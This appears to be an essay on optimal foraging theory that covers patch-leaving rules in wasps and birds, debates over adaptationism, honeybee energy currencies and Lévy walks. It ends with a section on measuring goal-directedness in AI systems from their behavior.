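| Marginal value theorem | 7.4 min | 4.1 min | 100% |
| Giving up when units are 1.6 minutes apart | 7.4 min | 4.1 min | About 100% |
| Fixed time (6 minutes) | 6 min | 6 min | 98% |
| Fixed number (6.7 units) | 2.0 min | 8.1 min | 78% |

The fixed-number rule does badly because it makes the bird leave rich patches quickly and stay a long time in poor ones. Under the fixed-time rule, the bird stays equally long in every patch, whatever its quality, but this reduces its food intake by only 2%. Here too, a large difference in behavior would not be visible from the score.

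The example assumes that food arrives at a smoothly falling rate. Real animals find food irregularly, so a long gap may just be bad luck. In 1981 Iwasa and colleagues showed that when food is found by chance, the best rule depends on how each find should change the forager's estimate of what is left. If every patch starts with the same number of items, each find means there is one fewer left, and the fixed-number rule works best. If patches vary greatly, finding an item is a sign that the patch is rich, which favors the giving-up rule. In an intermediate case, items are scattered independently at random, so earlier finds provide no information about what remains, and the forager should stay for a fixed time.

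Much of the evidence about which rules animals use comes from parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects that their young then eat. For these wasps, a patch is a cluster of hosts. Most species run out of time before they run out of eggs, so selection should favor finding hosts quickly. Wajnberg lists more than 20 species that stayed longer in patches with more hosts, and five that showed no effect. Most of these wasps were therefore not leaving after a fixed number of hosts or a fixed time. By contrast, tree sparrows in a field experiment spent the same average time in patches of five different qualities, as the fixed-time rule predicts, although individual stays varied widely.

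The giving-up rule should fail when travel times change. With 25-minute trips and identical patches, the bird in the example should stay until units are coming 4.9 minutes apart, so a bird that still left at 2.5 would leave too early. Researchers have tested the effect of travel time in wasps by holding them captive for different lengths of time between patches. In four of the five species that Wajnberg lists, the wasps stayed longer in the next patch after a longer wait. A fixed giving-up time cannot explain that, at least if the wasps found hosts at the same rate after short and long waits.

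The theorem also predicts that a forager will reduce patches of different quality to the same level before leaving. Wajnberg found only two tests of this in parasitoids, and only one of the two species behaved as predicted.

### How a wasp might leave without measuring its success

Waage (1977), in *Behavioural aspects of foraging in the parasitoid Nemeritis canescens (Gran.)*, asked what determines how long one of these wasps stays among its hosts. In 1979, Waage proposed a rule that became the standard reference for later work. The hosts leave a scent, and a wasp responding strongly to it turns back sharply at the edge of the patch. The response fades as the wasp gets used to the scent, but each egg the wasp lays partly restores the response. The wasp walks off the patch when the response is too weak to make it turn around.

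Wajnberg gives the rule as an equation for the total stay:

$$\text{stay} = \frac{aP + \sum_i I_i - r^*}{b}.$$

Here P is the number of hosts, a converts this into the strength of the wasp's initial response, I_i is the boost from the i-th egg, r* is the level at which the wasp leaves, and b is how fast the response fades. For example, suppose 20 hosts produce an initial response of 10, which fades by 1 per minute, and the wasp leaves when the response falls to 2. A wasp that lays no eggs leaves after 8 minutes, while one that lays four eggs, each adding 1.5, leaves after 14.

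This wasp will stay longer in better patches, as the theorem predicts, but it doesn't need to know its average rate of success or anything about other patches. It might also stay longer after a long trip, if its response to the scent had more time to recover on the way. That would look like an adjustment to travel time, although the wasp would not be keeping track of it.

Waage's rule should work badly where hosts are spread evenly among patches. There, each egg laid leaves one fewer host, so laying an egg should make the wasp more inclined to leave. In *Patch departure mechanisms and optimal host exploitation in an insect parasitoid* (1999), Driessen and Bernstein report that laying an egg did suddenly increase the tendency to leave in the same species, by then called *Venturia canescens*. In 2006 Amat and colleagues found no effect in either direction.

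Both kinds of rule are common. Wajnberg lists 16 species in which finding a host or laying an egg made the wasp more likely to stay, and 13 in which it had the opposite effect. Two species, including Waage's, are on both lists. Different experimental methods may explain some of the conflicting results, but wasps from different populations of the same species can also follow different rules. Even a single wasp's response can change, as in *Aphidius rhopalosiphi*, which lays its eggs in aphids. It starts out more inclined to stay after each attack and becomes more inclined to leave as it runs low on eggs.

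Each species may have the rule that suits how its hosts are distributed. Simulations support this hypothesis for a few species whose hosts are well studied, including *Venturia canescens*. In these simulations, wasps that used the observed rule behaved much as the marginal value theorem predicts. But Wajnberg says that for most species on the lists, nobody knows enough about the hosts to test the hypothesis.

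So wasps with opposite responses to the same event can both come close to the theorem's prediction, each in a suitable habitat. Leaving at about the right time is therefore weak evidence of which rule a wasp uses. Timing wasps more carefully helps only up to a point, because doubling the initial response, the boost from each egg, the leaving level and the rate of fading together does not change any predicted stay. Wajnberg similarly notes that records of stays cannot separate the strength of the initial response from how fast it fades.

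A forager may not need a rule for leaving. Barack's *What Is Foraging?* describes a dispute over an experiment in which people had three minutes to name as many animals as they could. Hills and colleagues concluded that the participants searched their memories the way a forager searches a landscape of patches. Abbott and colleagues then showed that random search through a suitably structured network of words could produce the same effects.

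### Learning when to leave

A forager that learns can do better than one with a fixed rule, because it can adjust to a new habitat. The ecologist J. G. Ollason proposed a model of such a forager in 1980. Wajnberg reports that foragers in models of this kind start without the knowledge the theorem assumes, but behave much as it predicts once they have sampled enough patches.

Achieving this takes little learning. Suppose the bird in the example remembers only its average intake rate over the last patch and the trip that followed, and leaves the next patch when its current rate falls to that level. It has been staying in each patch for 6 minutes when trips suddenly lengthen from 9 minutes to 25. After the first long trip, it remembers gaining 6 units in 31 minutes, or 0.194 per minute. Its intake rate in the new patch falls to this level after 10.4 minutes, so it leaves then. In the next patch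 it stays for 10.0 minutes, within a few seconds of the best possible stay.

The bird needs only a sense of how well it is doing now and how well it did recently. It never compares different lengths of stay, and nothing in its memory represents the best one. Eliassen (2009) notes that classic models such as the marginal value theorem often do not explain how a forager could arrive at the optimal behavior. A simple memory like this is one possible explanation.

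Researchers can detect this kind of learning by making trips unpredictable. If trips take 9 or 25 minutes at random, the average is 17, and the theorem's best stay is 8.2 minutes after every trip. The bird with a short memory will instead stay for about 6 minutes after a short trip and 10 after a long one. It gets only about 1.5% less food as a result, but the difference between its stays is easy to see.

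According to Nonacs, starlings in a 1990 experiment made this kind of mistake, staying longer when their last trip had been longer, and pigeons in 1992 also responded to their latest trip instead of the average. This is good evidence that the birds weren't calculating the long-run average correctly. It doesn't prove that they were relying on a short memory of their intake, because a bird might also stay longer if a long trip made it hungrier. But in another starling experiment, published in 1994, 11 of 12 birds behaved as the theorem predicts even though travel times varied.

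A forager that learns from recent intake should also stay longer in a patch if the previous one was poor, because it has come to expect less from the habitat. Of the five parasitoid species for which Wajnberg lists a clear result, three did this. The other two, including Waage's wasp, stayed longer after a good patch. Such learning may be common, but it doesn't explain how all of these wasps decide.

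### The behavioral gambit

Researchers who test the marginal value theorem usually work out the best behavior for their own experiment and ask whether the animal shows it. Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013), in *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, argue that this approach depends on an assumption that is sometimes wrong. What they call the behavioral gambit is the assumption that the psychological mechanisms an animal uses, such as learning, do not prevent it from behaving optimally in the situation under study. (They modeled the name on the "phenotypic gambit", a similar assumption about genes.)

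Natural selection acts on rules that animals use in many situations. Suppose a lineage of birds lives in habitats with 9-minute trips 90% of the time and 25-minute trips the rest. If the birds always stay for 6 minutes, they lose about 5% of their food in the unusual habitat, or about 0.5% overall. Selection would favor a more flexible rule only if the birds lost less than that to extra brain tissue or mistakes while learning. A researcher who tested these birds with 25-minute trips would find them leaving 40% too early and might conclude that they were foraging badly, even though their rule could be the best one available to them.

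The gambit of assuming optimal behavior sometimes works, and it seems to have been a good shortcut for studying animals that either find food themselves or join others that have found it. *A unified modelling approach for producer-scrounger games in complex ecological conditions* describes a simulation in which such animals used a plausible decision rule instead of going straight to the theoretical optimum. The simulation reproduced almost all of the published predictions and experimental results on this subject.

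McNamara and Houston (2009), in *Integrating function and mechanism*, called for biologists to study the benefits of behavior together with the mechanisms that produce it. This means modeling how rules evolve instead of finding the best single act. The researcher specifies a set of possible rules and the range of environments in which the animals evolved, finds which rule does best overall, and then predicts what an animal with that rule would do in an experiment.

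*The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, a later paper by Fawcett, Fallenstein, McNamara, Houston and colleagues, gives several examples of apparently irrational behavior that this method can explain. Birds, insects and fish tend to prefer a food source they discovered while hungry over an equally good one, and in some experiments they preferred it even to a better one. Simulations show that this preference, which looks like a mistake in a laboratory, can evolve if conditions alternate slowly between good and bad, the best food differs between the two, and the animals cannot tell directly which conditions they are in. Hunger is then a sign of bad times, when choosing well matters most for survival.

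The same reasoning might explain why captive pigeons stay too long in patches, if their ancestors faced predators or other dangers when they moved between patches. But it is easy to invent a suitable past for almost any behavior. Fawcett and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say a model that explains a bias should also predict which animals will show it most strongly.

Many biases are expected to be stronger in animals whose environments fluctuate widely, such as those that depend on short-lived clusters of fruit or nectar, than in animals that graze on plentiful grass. One example is the contrast effect, in which an animal responds differently to the same conditions depending on whether earlier conditions were better or worse. Researchers have found contrast effects in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons.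 The results for bees fit the prediction, but testing it properly would require measuring the bias in many more species and recording in detail how much their natural environments fluctuate.

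## Can a claim that an animal optimizes be refuted?

A biologist can suggest that pigeons stay too long in a patch because moving was dangerous for their ancestors, or that bees take a longer route to reach a rich flower before their competitors. Either suggestion may be right. But if biologists can answer every failed prediction with a new suggestion, it is hard to see what behavior would show that an animal isn't optimizing. Biologists have argued about this since the 1970s.

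### Adaptive stories

Gould and Lewontin (1979) made the most famous attack in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They criticized adaptationism, roughly the view that natural selection is so powerful that most traits are close to the best possible. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. In St. Mark's in Venice, each one contains a mosaic that fits it beautifully, but putting a dome on round arches creates spandrels whether or not anyone wants mosaics. A trait can likewise be useful without having evolved for that use.

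Their other complaint matters more for foraging. They wrote that when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists usually look for another and hardly consider that the trait may not be an adaptation.

One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a 1976 experiment in which David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs while the real male was away. Barash did this once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterward. The returning males were aggressive toward both the model and their mates the first time, but by the end they hardly bothered their mates. Barash reasoned that a male has more to fear from a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the model was a fake. When another team repeated the experiment with a related species, the males never attacked their mates. The team suggested that replacement mates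 might be scarcer in that species, which would make both results consistent with evolutionary theory.

This is a fair complaint about how biologists reason, but the example also shows that an adaptive explanation can fail. Gould and Lewontin themselves propose a test, in which a male first sees the model after the eggs are laid. If he attacked his mate as fiercely as the earlier males did, that would be evidence against Barash's explanation. The story about scarce mates could also be tested by counting unpaired females in both species.

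### What an optimality model tests

John Maynard Smith had given the standard defense in 1978, a year before the spandrels paper. An optimality model needs a currency, which is the quantity the animal supposedly maximizes or minimizes, such as energy per minute. It also needs a list of the animal's options and constraints, such as how fast it can fly. Maynard Smith accepted that researchers have to assume optimality, and said the hypothesis they test is that the behavior serves a particular function. Geoffrey Parker and Maynard Smith argued similarly in 1990 that researchers use the models to test their understanding of constraints, not to show that selection produces optimal solutions.

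Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*, replied that if nobody can test the assumption of optimality, there can be no evidence for optimal foraging. (Ollason had proposed one of the first models of a forager that learns when to leave a patch.) They listed their reasons in what they considered decreasing order of importance:

1. Natural selection maximizes only reproduction. Feeding and avoiding predators interfere with each other, so we shouldn't expect an animal to be as good as possible at either.
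2. Evolution doesn't solve problems in the way a designer does, because the problem changes as the animal evolves.
3. Optimal behavior may not exist in nature. The right genetic variation may be missing, the environment may keep changing, or the animal may never finish learning.
4. Biologists cannot know in advance what a behavior is for, so they can always find some function for which it is optimal.
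5. They also cannot know which features of the environment matter to the animal without watching its behavior, which makes tests of function circular.
6. Many published tests were poor. Some used animals that violated the model's assumptions, and many looked only for agreement.
7. No model had received unequivocal support.
8. The claim that the theory stimulates useful research is an excuse for its failure.

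Some of these objections are weak. On learning, Pierce and Ollason say that foragers in two published models would take infinitely long to reach the optimum, but a forager can get very close much sooner. For example, the bird with a short memory came within seconds of the best length of stay by its second patch.

The fourth reason is logically correct. A bird that flies in circles is optimal if its goal is to fly in circles, and AI researchers have proved similar results about artificial agents. But some claims about function can still be tested. If a biologist says in advance that the bird is maximizing food per minute, and can measure the food, the measurements could refute the claim.

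In my view, their best point comes near the end of the list, and concerns what researchers do after such a failure.

The great tits that Cowie tested in 1977 stayed in patches longer than predicted. Cowie then allowed for the different amounts of energy the birds use in searching and traveling, which the first model had ignored, and the new predictions no longer differed significantly from the data. Pierce and Ollason object that Cowie should have measured this energy use before concluding that the birds foraged optimally. They also note that poor data make such agreement easier to get, since a small or noisy sample rarely differs significantly from a model's predictions.

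Stearns and Schmid-Hempel (1987) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Evolutionary Insights Should Not Be Wasted*. They agreed with some of the points near the end of the list but thought the rest misread the logic of optimization. They argued that "fitness" has a definite meaning in any particular model, though it may sound circular in general discussion. They added that the deepest axioms of every science are circular.

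In *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, Nonacs and Dill (1993) treat it as an axiom that a perfectly adapted animal leaves the most possible offspring. Since this is true by definition, they argue that ecologists shouldn't try to test whether animals are optimal overall. Ecologists should instead test models that each name a currency, meaning the quantity the animal is supposed to optimize, and reject the models that fail.

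Nonacs and Dill's experiments with ants show how such a claim can be tested. Colonies chose between a site with richer food and a safer site with poorer food. Ants that maximized energy would always choose the rich site, and ants that minimized deaths would always choose the safe one. Ants that maximized the colony's growth would weigh the extra growth from richer food against the loss of workers. Nonacs and Dill had separately measured how much each diet added to the brood, and colonies on full-strength food did not grow significantly faster than colonies on half-strength food. The difference in energy between the sites did not significantly predict the ants' choices, while the difference in growth explained 82% of the variation. The ants used both sites equally when the extra growth roughly made up for the workers lost.

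This is a good answer to the claim that functional hypotheses are untestable, because two currencies failed and the third was based on measurements made independently of the choices it had to explain. It also partly answers the first of the eight reasons, because the model included both feeding and danger.

Nonacs and Dill are right that particular optimization models can fail. But they also argue that an animal with less than a second to decide is optimizing under a time constraint if it uses a quick and fairly good rule of thumb. On that definition, a bee that compares routes and a bee that follows a simple rule could both count as optimizers. No model's failure refutes the general claim that animals optimize, so we cannot use that claim to learn how an animal chooses.

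### Honeybees that fly home with room to spare

Honeybees often leave a feeder that never runs dry before they have filled their crop, the pouch in which they carry nectar. We would not expect this if bees maximized energy gained per minute and carrying nectar took no energy. The feeder supplies nectar just as fast at the end of a visit as at the start, so a bee that has already made the trip would gain by filling its crop.

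Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, trained 12 bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 meters from the hive. Each flower held one microliter of sugar solution, and the team refilled the flower after every visit. They covered the flowers to control how long each bee had to fly before it could land on the next one. The average flight between flowers took about 4 seconds for one bee and 50 for another.

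A bee's full crop holds the nectar of about 55 of these flowers. The team estimated from earlier measurements that each extra milligram of nectar raises the energy needed for flight by about 1%, so each flower a bee empties makes it use more energy in flight for the rest of the trip.

Let G be the energy in the nectar the bee collects, C the energy it spends, and T the length of the whole cycle, including time in the hive. The team compared two currencies:

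$$\text{rate} = \frac{G-C}{T}, \qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{G-C}{C}.$$

With 20 seconds between flowers, a bee maximizes its rate by visiting 55 flowers and its efficiency by visiting 19. The team's equations and average measurements give these results:

| Flowers visited | Net energy per minute | Net energy per unit spent |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 12.0 joules | 9.9 |
| 30 | 13.4 joules | 9.7 |
| 55 | 14.7 joules | 8.7 |

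The bees' loads were close to the efficiency model's predictions and well below the rate model's. The efficiency model still fit better when the team doubled or halved their estimates of how much energy the bees used.

However, the bees adjusted less than the efficiency model predicts. On the best-fit line, a bee that should have visited 10 flowers visited about 15, and one that should have visited 40 visited about 35. Mistakes like these may reduce efficiency only slightly. In the table, a bee that visits 30 flowers instead of 19 loses only about 2% of its efficiency.

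A honeybee may favor efficiency, even when the hive could have more energy per minute, because a worker can fly only a limited amount in its life. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues point to evidence that its flight metabolism deteriorates with use. If a bee can spend only a fixed amount of energy in its life, it will bring home about 14% more by stopping at 19 flowers than by filling up at 55.

### Rescue or discovery?

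If the only evidence for a new currency (the quantity an animal is said to maximize) is the data that refuted the old one, the new currency only protects the claim that the animal optimizes. It starts to look like a discovery when it correctly predicts behavior that the old currency gets wrong and that wasn't used to choose the new one.

In *Central-place foraging in honey bees*, Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel (1986) acknowledge that their explanation is post hoc and try the new currency on a different experiment that Josué Núñez published in 1982. Núñez had varied the flow of nectar and the distance to the hive, which ranged from 100 to 2,000 meters.

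Núñez's bees carried more when nectar flowed faster and when the hive was farther away. The rate and efficiency models both predict this, so they had to be compared on the size of the loads. The rate model fit only if carrying nectar took more energy than physiological measurements allowed, while the efficiency model fit with a plausible value. The efficiency model also explained why loads stopped growing beyond about 1,000 meters, because it predicted that bees would already be filling their crops at that distance. But it wrongly predicted full crops at fast-flowing feeders within 600 meters of the hive.

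This test could have refuted the efficiency model, which might also have fit the data only with an impossible carrying cost. But the test was lenient, because Kacelnik and colleagues chose the cost that gave the best fit, and they proposed efficiency as the new currency after Núñez's results had been published. They warn that failing to reject a model does not prove it right.

Later measurements undermined the argument that bees raise their efficiency by leaving the crop partly empty. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that bees carrying the same weight of nectar used more energy when the reward rate was higher, which suggests that energy use depends on motivation and not just weight. *Honeybee economics* describes experiments that could not confirm the gain in efficiency. Efficiency either stayed the same or rose as bees drank more, and air temperature and sunshine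 had a much larger effect than the amount drunk.

Early studies suggested that bumblebees maximize their rate of energy gain, but a re-analysis, *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?*, found that efficiency, the energy gained per unit of energy spent, predicted their behavior equally well. It also found no clear reason why honeybees should maximize efficiency. If each worker can do only a limited amount of flying, maximizing efficiency would bring in the most energy per worker, but it would not necessarily produce new workers fastest. According to Higginson and Gilbert (2004), research on foraging bees had by then usually assumed that they maximize efficiency.

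The change of currency was therefore first made to save the claim that the animal optimizes. The new currency then passed one test it could have failed, but later lost some of its support. Simple rate maximization did worse, at least in the two experiments from the 1980s. Measurements of the energy a bee uses in flight provided evidence first against one currency and then against the other, although Pierce and Ollason had doubted that anyone could check a model's assumptions independently of the behavior.

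### Lévy walks

Researchers studying honeybees started with a behavior and looked for the currency that explained it, whereas research on Lévy walks started with a theoretically optimal pattern and looked for animals that followed it.

A Lévy walk is a random walk in which most steps are short but a few are enormously long. The probability of a step of length *l* follows a power law,

$$P(l) \propto l^{-\mu}, \qquad 1 < \mu \le 3,$$

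above some minimum length. The most important case is the inverse-square walk, in which μ is 2. If the shortest step is 1 meter, one step in ten is then longer than 10 meters, one in a hundred is longer than 100, and one in a thousand is longer than 1,000. The path forms clusters of short steps joined by long ones, and it looks much the same at any magnification.

In 1996 Viswanathan and colleagues reported this pattern in wandering albatrosses. Devices on the birds' legs recorded wet and dry periods. The researchers took the wet periods as feeding and the dry periods as flight, and the flight lengths seemed to follow a power law.

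Three years later, Viswanathan and colleagues argued that the inverse-square walk is the best way to search when targets are sparse and the searcher doesn't know where they are but can revisit them. The searcher starts each search close to the target it has just left. If it takes only short steps, it keeps covering the same ground. If it flies off in a straight line, it abandons a nearby target it could use again.

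The mathematical argument multiplies the average length of a step by the number of steps between finds. Let D be the typical distance between targets, measured in units of how far the animal can detect one. When D is large, the number of steps grows roughly as D to the power (μ − 1)/2. The average step grows as D to the power 2 − μ if μ is below 2, and hardly grows at all if μ is above 2. The distance the animal travels per find therefore grows as

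$$D^{(3-\mu)/2} \text{ for } \mu < 2, \qquad D^{(\mu-1)/2} \text{ for } \mu > 2.$$

Both exponents fall to one half as μ approaches 2. If D is 10,000, the distance is on the order of 1,000 units when μ is 1.5, 100 when μ is 2 (an inverse-square walk), and 10,000 when μ is 3, ignoring constants and slower-growing terms.

### What was wrong with the albatross data

Edwards and colleagues re-examined the albatross data in 2007. As *On the Origin and Characteristics of Noise-Induced Lévy Walks of E. Coli* explains, some of the longest "flights" were periods when the bird was dry because it was still sitting on its island. Without these false flights, the power law disappeared. Edwards and colleagues also found no good evidence of Lévy walks in earlier data on bumblebees and deer.

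Part of the trouble was that researchers often identified power laws by plotting the data on logarithmic axes and looking for a straight line. Many other distributions also look nearly straight over a limited range. *Incorrect Likelihood Methods Were Used to Infer Scaling Laws* later criticized the statistics behind similar claims about marine predators.

Simon Benhamou raised a deeper problem in 2007. An animal that switches between two ordinary random walks, one with short steps inside a food patch and one with long steps between patches, can produce what looks like a Lévy walk. For instance, suppose 97% of its steps average 4 meters and the other 3% average 90 meters, with each kind following the exponential distribution of an ordinary random walk:

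| Steps longer than | Inverse-square Lévy walk | Mixture of two ordinary walks | One ordinary walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 meters | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 meters | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 meters | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 2 million | Practically never |

A researcher with a few hundred recorded steps could easily rule out the single ordinary walk but would struggle to rule out the mixture. The mixture differs from the hypothesized walk mainly in steps of several hundred meters or more, and the sample would contain very few of those. The longest steps are therefore the most informative, and they were recorded incorrectly in the albatross data.

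A forager on a Lévy walk can ignore its surroundings and draw its steps from a fixed distribution, but one that switches between two walks may be responding to food, searching closely where it finds some and moving on where it doesn't.

The claim that albatrosses perform Lévy flights has since regained support. *Lévy patterns in seabirds are multifaceted describing both spatial and temporal patterning* cites work by Humphries and colleagues as strong evidence for it, with flight times following a power law when food is scarce. Limiting the claim to scarce food fits the theory, which had restricted the advantage to sparse targets since 1999. The limit would look more like an attempt to save the claim if the pattern had turned up only where food was plentiful.

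### Is the pattern optimal?

Even if an animal's movement is a genuine Lévy walk, that does not show that selection favored it as a way of searching. That inference relies on mathematics that Levernier and colleagues challenged in *Inverse square Lévy walks are not optimal search strategies for d≥2* (2020). They accept that Lévy walks can be efficient, and in their simulations some beat ordinary random walks. But they argue that the inverse-square walk is not special in two or more dimensions. The best exponent depends on details of the model, so finding an exponent near 2 in nature is not evidence that selection produced it.

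Buldyrev and colleagues disputed this in a published comment, and Levernier and colleagues replied. The latest contribution, *Lévy walkers inside spherical shells with absorbing boundaries* (2026), supports the original claim. It shows that inverse-square walks minimize the time to reach the boundaries of rings and spherical shells. A walker that starts close enough to a curved boundary is in much the same position as one next to a flat wall, so only its distance from the wall matters. This reduces the problem to one dimension, where the inverse-square result is well understood.

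Both sides may be largely right. The inverse-square walk can be best when targets are extremely scarce and the searcher starts right beside one that it can revisit, even if it isn't best for searchers in general. The 2026 proof also concerns boundaries around the walker. It is expected to extend to scattered food, but this has not yet been proved.

Guinard and Korman (2020), in *Intermittent Inverse-Square Lévy Walks are Optimal for Finding Targets of All Sizes*, support the pattern in a different way. In their model, a searcher moves in a finite two-dimensional area and can detect targets only between steps. They prove that an inverse-square walk finds sparse targets of any size efficiently, while walks with other exponents do badly with either large targets or small ones. The inverse-square walk is therefore a good choice for an animal that doesn't know how big its targets are, even if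 another walk would be better for any given size.

*The evolutionary maintenance of Lévy flight foraging* describes simulations in which animals inherited their distribution of step lengths and competed under various conditions. Lévy walks often did well, possibly because they hedge against bad luck over many generations, but they may not be optimal in every environment. The usual argument for them also applies only to searchers with no memory. A bee on its trapline remembers where the flowers are, so the argument doesn't predict a Lévy walk there, and not finding one wouldn't count against the theory.

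## Can goal-directedness be measured from a network's behavior?

A biologist who claims that bees maximize energy per minute has named a specific goal, so the bees' behavior can prove the claim wrong. AI researchers often don't have such a specific claim to test. They may suspect that a network is pursuing a goal without knowing which one, or want to know how strongly it pursues a goal they have given it. Several groups have proposed ways to measure goal-directedness from behavior, and most build on an idea of Daniel Dennett's.

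### Dennett's intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its makeup and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

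Dennett argues that any system whose behavior this third strategy predicts reliably, over a wide range of cases, really does have beliefs and desires. The strategy works for people, most mammals, and chess computers, which won't take your knight if they would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett even uses it for clams and thermostats. The test depends only on behavior, so a planner and a well-tuned heuristic can both pass.

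In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), Dennett recommended this approach to researchers who study animal behavior. They could describe what an animal seems to believe and want without committing to a theory of how its brain processes information, then use these descriptions to make testable predictions. His main example was the calls of vervet monkeys.

*Monkey Talk* (2006), a philosophy blog post, recounts a vervet experiment from one of Dennett's later books. Researchers recorded one monkey's warning call and played it when there was no threat, until the others stopped responding. The group then also ignored a different-sounding call with much the same meaning. Distrust of the caller would explain this, whereas monkeys that had merely gotten used to the first sound should have responded to the new one. The experiment is a good test of those two explanations, but there are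 others. For example, the monkeys might treat the two calls as equivalent, so that getting used to one carries over to the other without any distrust of the caller.

Dennett saw this approach as allied with adaptationism and defended both in the same paper. An adaptationist assumes that an animal is well adapted and asks what its behavior is for, much as someone taking the intentional stance assumes that the animal is rational and asks what it wants. Dennett thought Gould and Lewontin had identified real dangers in careless adaptationist reasoning, but not a fundamental flaw in adaptationism itself.

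The two approaches do share a weakness. Bennett points out in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* that an animal's beliefs affect its behavior only in combination with its desires. If a prediction fails, we can therefore revise our view of the animal's beliefs, its desires, or both. The formal measures limit this freedom by requiring researchers to state in advance which goals they will consider.

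### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe the same behavior in two ways. A device description lists how the system responds to each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it. If both kinds of description are equally likely at the start, then after we observe some behavior *b*, the probability that the system is an agent is

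$$P(\text{agent} \mid b) = \frac{P(b \mid \text{agent})}{P(b \mid \text{agent}) + P(b \mid \text{device})}.$$

For example, suppose a mouse makes ten turns in a maze, all toward a piece of cheese. The agent description gives each turn a probability of 0.9, and the device description gives it 0.5. The whole path is then 1.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 357, times as probable under the agent description as under the device description, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is 99.7%. But suppose we notice that the mouse also turned toward the brighter passage every time. If we replace the device description with "turn toward the light", which also gives each turn a probability of 0.9, the probability that the mouse is an agent falls to 50%.

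Orseau and colleagues tested the method on paths through a small grid containing walls and four colored balloons. Their agents each wanted one of the balloons. Their devices responded only to what was directly in front of them and to their own last move. The table shows how badly each kind of description predicted the path, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave, so lower numbers are better:

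| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The agent description makes the straight path about 940 times as probable as the device description does, and the roundabout path almost 100,000 times as probable. The roundabout path is much less efficient, but it has the higher ratio because it is longer and so provides more evidence. The ratio measures how sure we should be that the system has one of the listed goals, not how well it pursues that goal.

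The answer also depends on whether we allow an agent to change its goal. On another path, the system headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device description scored 64.5 on this path. The agent description scored 92.1 if the agent had to keep the same goal throughout and 30.3 if it could change goals. So the system looks like an agent only if we allow agents to change goals, and otherwise looks like a device.

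The choice of devices is just as important. The devices in this experiment had no map and almost no memory, so they could not follow even the nearest-neighbor rule, which requires remembering which sites are left. Anything that used such a rule to reach a balloon efficiently would probably count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues consider including every possible computer program among the devices, with more weight on shorter programs. But some of those programs compute what a goal-seeker would do and then do it, which limits how much better the agent description can perform than the device description. They therefore suggest penalizing programs that take a long time to run.

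The method is not meant to detect planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a network in the Go program AlphaGo that is purely reactive and can play well without looking ahead. Saying that it wants to win is still much simpler than listing all the numbers inside it.

### Would the system adapt?

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on AI safety, compares two tic-tac-toe programs. One searches possible continuations for the best move, while the other looks up each position in a table. They play identically. But if the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program will still play perfectly, and the one with the table will lose to almost anyone.

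In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base their definition of an agent on this kind of difference. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake such a rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does.

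Let *m* stand for the way actions lead to results, and let π<sub>m</sub> be the policy that the system adopts when it is aware of *m*. The core of the definition is then that

$$\pi_m \neq \pi_{m'} \quad \text{for some } m \text{ and } m'.$$

The system must also adapt because of the effects its actions have. If its actions stop having any effect, it should stop responding to the change.

In one example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares, one on its left and one on its right. It reaches the square it heads for 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it heads left, the probability is 0.30. These probabilities swap if the researchers put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, or if they make the ice so slippery that the mouse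 goes the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese should respond to either change by heading left.

Researchers can also use such changes to find out what the mouse wants. Suppose they give it cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known this, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most networks trained by reward. The network's policy is fixed after training, so only the network together with its training process is an agent. This is less clear for a language model, which may change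 what it does without further training if we tell it that its actions now have different effects.

The definition distinguishes the two tic-tac-toe programs, but it would not distinguish a bee that plans from one that learns by trial and error. Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to learn about a change through repeated trials. Ten of the 15 bees that Lihoreau and colleagues tested with a rich flower changed their route to visit it first, which is the kind of adaptation the definition requires. But a bee could do this by comparing routes, learning from rewards, or following a fixed rule of starting with the richest flower it remembers.

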